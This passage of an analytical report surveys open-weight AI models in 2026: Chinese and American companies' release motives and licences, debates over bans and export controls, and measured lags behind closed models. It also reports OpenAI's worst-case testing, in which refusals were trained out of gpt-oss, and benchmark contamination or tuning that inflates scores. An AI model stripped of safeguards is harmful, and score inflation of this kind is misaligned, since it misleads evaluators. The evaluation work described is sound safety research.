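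Liang also told the investors that reaching a capability a few months earlier or later could change the outcome completely. If so, giving rivals the latest model is a real sacrifice, and commercial reasoning alone does not explain why DeepSeek keeps doing it. His belief in openness probably matters more at DeepSeek than Zuckerberg's does at Meta, partly because Liang controls more than 80% of the company and had put so much of his own money into it.

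### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, began with a closed model. Interconnected writes that the first Kimi attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights*, by the investment research firm Sacra, adds that DeepSeek had by then changed what customers expected. Chinese businesses could get a strong model for free and wanted to run it on their own machines, so Moonshot had to offer something similar to stay relevant.

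The release brought Moonshot attention, as Mistral 7B had done for Mistral. American programmers gradually began using the open Kimi models for coding, and the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups. It sold K3 only through its own service from 16 July until it published the weights on 27 July.

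K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total 1.56 terabytes, more than twice the size of DeepSeek-V3's, so most customers have to use a hosting company. Moonshot's new licence requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to receive a share of their sales. Companies can still run K3 internally for free.

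Kimi K2's licence had required much less. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes its one addition to the MIT licence, which required very successful products to display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot first used open releases to become known, then asked the businesses that profited from its models to pay.

Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, had been publishing models since before ChatGPT. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 was the best open model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and third among all available models. Zhipu sells access to it through an API and through coding subscriptions that cost $12.60 to $112 a month. Customers who try the free weights but find the 753-billion-parameter model too large to run can subscribe instead.

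Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would delay the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The licence then required the largest companies, those above a revenue threshold, to pass a security review. The Italian firm noze says in *GLM-5.3* that the licence works like the MIT licence for smaller companies, and that Z.ai decides what the review covers. A criminal group would never reach the revenue threshold, so the review does little against the most obvious misuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, a restriction that stays in place after launch.

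The table combines these accounts with the licence comparison in Lambert's lecture. The entry for MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, comes from Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*

| Model | Main condition |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek models since R1 | None beyond keeping the MIT notice |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display its name |
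| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | Commercial users need written permission |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | None beyond keeping the MIT notice |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Companies that sell access and take in over $20 million a year need a separate agreement; the display rule remains |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Companies with over $10 billion in revenue need a security review |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (2026) | None beyond keeping the MIT notice |

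### Explanations for Chinese openness

These companies sell different things, yet almost all the leading Chinese developers have released the weights of strong models. Observers usually attribute this to conditions that Chinese companies share.

Foreign customers' distrust of services hosted in China is one explanation, but at least before Kimi K3, it better explains why open Chinese models found users abroad than why their developers wanted such users. Interconnected notes that some users refuse to send sensitive data outside their own systems, let alone to a Chinese company. Open weights solve this problem, as when Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through an American host. But a foreign company that runs the weights itself or uses an American host pays the developer nothing unless the licence requires it. Many foreigners were also willing to use a Chinese service directly, and DeepSeek's own app reached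 the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025.

Chinese developers are also short of chips because American export controls limit what they can buy. A company that needs its chips to train the next model has few left for serving customers, and Moonshot's paused sign-ups are good evidence of this. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model for customers on their own chips. Access to chips may also explain why some Chinese companies release more of their models than others. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. ByteDance, probably one of those companies, has kept its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its largest models.

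A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to find partners, but it can use their computers without publishing its weights, as Mistral did when it sold Mistral Large through Microsoft. Offering a free download is only the simplest way to find many partners quickly. Kimi K3's licence comes close to Mistral's arrangement with Microsoft, since large hosts now need a contract.

Recruitment is a third possible reason. Webster writes that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how openness could attract investment and talent. Liang told his investors that openness gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). But rivals still tried to hire DeepSeek's researchers, and Liang said the share options employees received after the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing them. Openness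 seems to help little-known companies recruit more than it helps famous ones keep their staff.

The Chinese government has encouraged openness, but there is little evidence that this encouragement caused the releases. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan, which predates large language models. Beijing benefits when programmers around the world use Chinese technology and when Chinese models undercut American ones on price.

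The companies' behaviour suggests that the Chinese government permitted open weights more than it pushed for them. Moonshot started with a closed model, and ByteDance and Alibaba have kept important models closed without any visible penalty. In an unconfirmed transcript translated by The Low Down, Liang says that the government "won't give me a single cent". That is an exaggeration, because a state AI fund joined the funding round, but the fund contributed only about 980 million yuan, or 2% of the total. Webster argues that Beijing could certainly have stopped releases such as Kimi K3, so officials must have found the risks acceptable.

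Price competition in China explains more. When DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, it cost about one yuan per million tokens to run, one-seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance soon matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said in 2024 that he had not expected this and that DeepSeek still made a small profit. In 2026 he told investors that China had far too many companies building models, while the United States had perhaps three.

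In a price war, a company gives up little revenue by publishing an ordinary model's weights, though low prices don't make publishing profitable. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, a start-up whose model was no better could hardly charge much for it, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 six months later. The start-ups also needed attention, and they needed other companies' computers to serve the customers it brought. These two needs and the price war explain Moonshot's change of policy better than government support does. They explain DeepSeek's releases less well, because DeepSeek was committed to openness before the price war began.

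### Closed flagships, departures and stock-market plans

In spring 2026 several Chinese developers seemed to be pulling back from open releases. Old Zhang's AI Learning listed MiniMax's ban on unapproved commercial use and Alibaba's decision to offer Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API. Alibaba had already been keeping large models closed for more than a year, so its decision was less of a change than it seemed.

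Alibaba also lost Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Qwen and its best-known advocate among outside programmers, who resigned in March, around the same time as several colleagues. The departures raised doubts about whether Alibaba would keep releasing weights, but the releases continued. Qwen3.8-27B, published in August, gained more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, and 凤凰网 reports that no earlier model had become popular there so quickly. Its success shows that Alibaba still publishes good small models, but it is weak evidence about the largest ones, which are the most useful to a company trying to catch up with the leaders.

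Investors may add to the pressure on these companies to charge for their models. 孔 (2026), in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*, reports that DeepSeek was preparing to list on the stock market in 2027 and that Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. Zhipu and MiniMax had already listed there. Shareholders will want to know why other companies can sell these models without paying the developers. Kimi K3's licence is one answer. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, even with a listing approaching. Liang's answer is that DeepSeek could live on API sales if it had to.

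Charging hosts also exposes Moonshot to American regulators. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has argued that American law may treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the American government could block by putting the company on a sanctions list. Moonshot's licence therefore gives the government a clearer way to restrict Kimi K3 than it had with earlier Kimi models.

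### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials began discussing their own restrictions in June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes private talks that the commerce ministry led with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi's July speech had also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a crackdown on open models, but that fear of dissidents using them probably would not, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

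The ministry published draft rules on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The rules would cover running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through an API, website or app. They would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on important and sensitive national data.

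The exemption protects people who already use DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3, whose weights are public, but it does not clearly cover the next model, which is not public until its release. Starting on 16 October, before the rules were final, exporters had to register certain transfers. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration has therefore not stopped open releases, but it gives officials a chance to examine a model before its weights leave China.

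The draft also lets a company sell foreign customers access to a restricted model through an API without permission, but the company may need permission to publish the model's weights. If Beijing grants permission readily, the rule will add only a little paperwork. If it refuses for the strongest models, Chinese developers will still be able to sell access to them abroad, but foreign developers who are behind will no longer be able to build on their weights.

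## Why OpenAI, Google and other US companies added open models

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI sell closed models but have also released the weights of smaller or older ones. Nvidia, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which mainly sell chips, cloud computing and a training service respectively, have released the weights of models that seem to be among their best. Anthropic is the only leading American developer that has released no weights.

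| Released | Model | The company's best model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google's Gemma 7B | Gemini Ultra, closed and far stronger |
| March 2024 | xAI's Grok-1 | Grok-1 itself, though xAI announced its successor eleven days later |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | o3, closed, with GPT-5 following two days later |
| August 2025 | xAI's Grok 2 | Grok 4, two generations newer |
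| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nemotron 3 Ultra itself |
| July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling | Inkling itself |
| December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | Unclear, since Amazon published no comparison with its closed models |

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit, including one about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority.

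On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It came in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a separate usage policy. The larger has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about 4 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

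OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the two open-weight models' percentage scores with those of the company's closed reasoning models on a version of MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages.

| Model | Weights | Average | French | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | 88.8 | 90.6 | 78.0 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 85.2 | 87.4 | 70.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 81.3 | 84.6 | 62.4 |
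| o3-mini | Closed | 80.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 75.7 | 80.2 | 50.1 |

On this test the larger open model was 7.5 points behind o3 and about level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had launched in January. It did better on reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the model matched or beat o4-mini in competition programming, mathematics and using software tools, though in the model card OpenAI wrote only that it came close to o4-mini in programming and tool use. It nearly matched o3 on questions about health.

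With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave away something close to a model it still sold. The loss was small, because GPT-5 replaced both o3 and o4-mini in ChatGPT two days later. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, or about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training. OpenAI also kept the training data and the details of its methods to itself. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company in its headline as "keeping its most valuable IP under wraps".

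Rivals could still use gpt-oss to train their own models. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its hosted models from customers, but gpt-oss shows all of its reasoning, which makes it more useful for distillation. Its Apache 2.0 license does not forbid that use, and Meta reportedly used gpt-oss to help train Muse Spark.

OpenAI explained the release by saying that open models complemented its hosted ones, let organisations run AI on their own machines, and made AI affordable in emerging markets. It also wanted American-made models to spread "democratic AI rails". The open model trails o3 by 15.6 points in Yoruba but by only 6 in French, which weakens the argument about emerging markets.

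Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) that April put more weight on customer demand. Businesses wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify selling only closed models as its lead shrank. This explanation is more convincing than the idea that OpenAI changed its principles. Companies that must keep their data on their own servers could not use OpenAI's API, and could already download Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. OpenAI therefore lost few sales by offering them gpt-oss, and might later sell them other products.

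### How OpenAI judged the risk

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, so OpenAI tested gpt-oss after modifying it as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

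The altered gpt-oss model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" risk level in its safety rules. In biology it was slightly more capable than existing open models. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

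Part of this reasoning depends on what other companies have already released, because each strong open model makes it easier to argue that the next adds little risk. But the fixed "High" level still limits what OpenAI can publish. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and relying on safeguards that users could have removed if they had the weights, so the reasoning that permitted gpt-oss would probably have ruled out releasing them.

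### Gemma and Grok

In his April 2023 memo, Sernau urged Google to publish some small models. Google did so ten months later with Gemma, although there is no public evidence that the memo persuaded anyone. The first Gemma models had 2 and 7 billion parameters. By Google's own figures, the larger one scored 64.3 on MMLU, compared with 83.7 for Gemini Ultra, Google's closed flagship. Few Gemini customers would have accepted a gap that large, so Google risked little revenue.

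Later Gemma models were better but stayed small enough to run on a laptop or a single GPU. Keeping them small protects Gemini more reliably than releasing only older models would, because a small model can use Google's latest methods and still lack the knowledge of a large one. It also suits Google's business, since programmers who learn on Gemma may go on to use its phone software and rent its servers.

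Google's original terms for Gemma listed forbidden uses and required anyone who passed on a modified version to impose the same restrictions. A company building on Gemma had to consider whether its own customers would comply. When Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, Alibaba and OpenAI were already offering good models under that licence. The switch removed a reason to choose Alibaba's Qwen over Gemma, and although Google gave up some control over Gemma, it kept full control of Gemini.

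xAI has mostly published models it no longer needs. It released Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in March 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, partly for abandoning its promise of openness, and publishing Grok-1 made that complaint look more consistent. The weights were those of the base model, without the post-training that had turned it into a chatbot.

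xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, about a year after the model's launch. According to Zhang, Zhang and Xu's figures, even a leading model has lost nearly all its share of revenue by that age, so xAI gave up almost no revenue. The licence still forbade people from using Grok 2 to train other models, except by fine-tuning Grok 2 itself. A lagging competitor could study or adapt it, but DeepSeek's models were stronger by then and had fewer conditions.

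### Nemotron, Inkling and Ergo

Nvidia sells the chips on which most companies train and run AI. Google runs Gemini largely on chips it designed itself, but a business that downloads an open model will usually buy or rent Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore profits from good open models whoever makes them, and it has no closed flagship model that could lose sales to Nemotron, its own open family. Nvidia also publishes much of Nemotron's training data, which would help its competitors if it made its money from models but instead helps it find more buyers for its chips.

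Nvidia gives away its best Nemotron models, but they are not at the frontier. In tests that Amazon ran for the launch of Ergo, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7% of the tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 74.2% for Ergo. Amazon is a competitor, and the low score may partly reflect how it set up Nemotron.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as for DeepSeek-V3.

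Thinking Machines Lab admitted that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended the model as a base for others to adapt, preferably through Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service. The free model and the paid service are complements in Spolsky's sense. Inkling was the company's best general model, but releasing it gave rivals little they could not get elsewhere, because GLM-5.2 was already free and slightly ahead in one comparison of web design. Two weeks later the company added Inkling-Small, which *Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes as performing comparably at about a quarter of the size.

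Amazon's motive is similar. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, Amazon said customers had asked it for a model, particularly an open-weight one from an American provider. Amazon designed Ergo together with its Trainium chips and sells access to the model through its cloud. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily customers could run it elsewhere at first. If Ergo runs best on Amazon's servers, many people who could use it for free will pay Amazon anyway.

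Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests, including software engineering, where it scored 65.4% to Kimi's 58.6%. Kimi won eight of the nine public benchmarks in the same comparison. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it kept them out of training, while public tests can leak into any developer's data. But Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, and it probably had such work in mind when it built Ergo. Customers whose work differs from Amazon's have more reason to look at the public results.

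The comparison includes closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Amazon, so it doesn't show how far Ergo trails Amazon's best model. In any case, Amazon had few model sales to lose. It earns far more from renting out computers, including to customers who run other companies' models on them.

### The threat of a ban in 2026

The American government at first encouraged open weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get, and let developers choose between open and closed release. OpenAI released gpt-oss thirteen days later, though it had been planning the model for months.

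A year later, officials were less comfortable with open models because the one attracting the most attention, Kimi K3, was Chinese. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report of 20 July that officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. These included limits on government purchasing and warnings about cybersecurity. The Commerce Department had earlier studied putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

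Four days after the report, 25 companies published a letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed afterwards, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Many stood to benefit from open models because they sell chips, host models or build products on them.

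In the letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open models let organisations avoid paying frontier-model prices for ordinary tasks and depending on one supplier. They admit that nobody can recall released weights or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. They also defend distillation but accept legal action against unlawful copying of closed models.

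Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said that a ban on open-weight models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading companies' support was genuine. A ban on Chinese models would have removed some of OpenAI's and Google's cheapest competitors, so signing the letter went against their most obvious interest. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter never mentions China and a broad restriction might also have covered their own open models, gpt-oss and Gemma.

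### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. In his view, this danger was the same whether or not the government published the model's weights, so banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it. His second fear was misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He considered open models riskier than closed ones for this, because developers cannot easily add safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them.

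*Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Amodei also rejected the claim that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. This is the weakest part of the signatories' argument. A hospital or power company could defend itself with a hosted model if it trusts the supplier with its data. Open weights help defenders who lack that trust or can't get access. They also help attackers whom a supplier would have blocked, and neither side showed which effect is larger.

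*Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* (李, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for three measures rather than a ban on open-weight models: tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would apply to both open and closed models, but they might be harder for open models to pass, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. A strict test could therefore stop the strongest open releases without an explicit ban.

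These concerns are a good reason to keep Anthropic's strongest models closed, but they don't fully explain why the company has never published a small or outdated Claude, which by Amodei's own standard might be a public good. Anthropic probably also has commercial reasons. It depends on selling access to its models and has no advertising, public cloud or chip business that a free Claude could support. It also worries about distillation, which published weights would make easier. OpenAI depends heavily on model sales too and still released gpt-oss, so Anthropic's business model helps explain its choice but didn't force it.

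### What Washington did instead

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review would be voluntary. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) adds that the plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open American models could be reviewed later if their abilities increased sharply.

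The exemption makes sense while America's open models are clearly weaker than its closed ones. It would be hard to defend for an open model near the frontier, because a bad test result would come too late once the weights were online. Support for openness also had limits. That month, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

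*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US government had not put Chinese open-model developers on the Entity List over distillation, and that there were restrictions on government purchasing instead of a general ban. American companies could still build products on Kimi or Qwen.

A ban would also have come too late for models that people had already copied. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau targeted one such point in November with a rule to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule could make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models, but the weights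 they have already published remain just as easy to download.

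## How far open models trail the closed frontier

Researchers' estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The shortest lags come from broad indexes measured on the day a strong open model appeared, and the longest come from tests whose questions developers are not supposed to have seen.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. This estimate is a poor starting point for a trend because Epoch did not yet have a combined index and compared models on individual benchmarks instead.

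In October 2025 Epoch AI measured the gap again with its Capabilities Index, covering the period since January 2023. Open models matched the best closed models' scores an average of 3.5 months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The best open score was an average of 7 points below the best closed score at the same time, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The gap varied widely within that period. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, though Epoch AI counted its score of 125 as level with GPT-4's 126 only because the difference was within the noise. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

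Slow testing can also make open models look worse than they are. In October 2025 the best open model with a score was DeepSeek's May update of R1, at 139.6, about 10 points below GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI warned that newer open models were probably better but that it did not yet have enough results to score them. By May 2026 it had scored a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B-A22B at 145.8, with GPT-5 still at 150, so the gap in October 2025 had been about 4 points.

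Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Compared with Epoch's earlier estimate, this is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because Epoch averaged over days this time instead of scores, and four months is within the earlier interval.

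The points suggest a longer lag than the months do. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, closing the gap would take

8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.57 years, or about 7 months.

The four-month figure is lower mainly because Epoch AI used a generous rule for what counts as catching up. The stricter rule gave six months. The choice of rule matters because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, but their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

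These figures also cover models that need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

### One closed model, three different lags

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, began the era of reasoning models. Testers differ on how long open developers took to match it.

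Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On it, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, exactly the time since o1-preview's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran their own selection of reasoning benchmarks and found R1 12.1 points behind. Only its May 2025 update caught up, after 8.5 months.

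The third answer comes from WeirdML, which tests models on writing code for 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that neither version of R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1 models on them. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, newer models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had only roughly matched DeepSeek's.

| Tests | First open model to catch up | Time taken |
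|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues' reasoning benchmarks | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| WeirdML | None by August 2025 | More than 11 months |

WeirdML is a single benchmark, and the result might just reflect its odd tasks, so in 2026 the same team extended the comparison to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For most of them, the team set a threshold at every 5% of the maximum score and measured the time from when a closed model first passed it to when an open model did. This gave about 110 usable lags.

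The best open models trailed the closed frontier by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

### Why private tests give longer lags

Developers collect training text from the web, where public test questions end up, often with their answers. A model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently did on MATH-500.

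Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can also tune a model for a benchmark without using its questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble the test and using them for reinforcement learning. The model improves at that kind of task, but perhaps not at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Keeping the test private prevents memorising but only partly prevents this kind of training, since developers usually know what sort of task to expect.

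All developers face this temptation, so it explains the longer lag on private tests only if open developers gave in to it more. Epoch AI considers that plausible. The WeirdML team suggests that large closed companies have more paying customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores for attention. The team suspects that the gap on real work is wider still, but has no direct data on it.

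Some flaws in the private tests exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company, where a faulty installation can lower the score unnoticed. OpenAI also had access to problems from FrontierMath, which the team counted as a private benchmark, and this could have raised its models' scores. The team also had to judge which lags to exclude because an important model had not been tested. It used Claude Opus 4.7 for most of these judgments and overruled it in some cases.

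The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides a better-controlled comparison because it runs every model itself and committed to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own report, using benchmarks it chose, made V4 Pro look about two months behind.

CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

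p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI estimated every θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then stretched the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

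In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it was released in June, and that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. The table combines the two evaluations, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
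| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 42 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46 | – | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 97 | 99 | 100 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench, the private programming test, and by 6 on the public one. The difference looks like strong but inconclusive evidence of tuning to the public test or leaked questions. PortBench also requires longer and different work, so open models may just be worse at it. In mathematics, all three models score near the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap.

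A tester's small choices can shift scores by as much as the differences in the lower rows. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower.

### Cyber skills

Governments watch the gap in hacking ability most closely, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes available without safeguards. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months on a cyber version of its index, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. In September the group had found about the same lag on a very different task, judging from photographs whether people had assembled IKEA furniture correctly.

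The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result in July with an earlier model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step without help, where GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. UK AISI trusts the network results less because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

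The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a third estimate, from Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long the hacking tasks they could handle would take a human expert. Open models were 5.7 months behind. The best models' task length had been doubling in the same time, so open models could manage tasks about half as long. But the number of tokens a model was allowed to use could make more difference than the lag. When the researchers let one closed model use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

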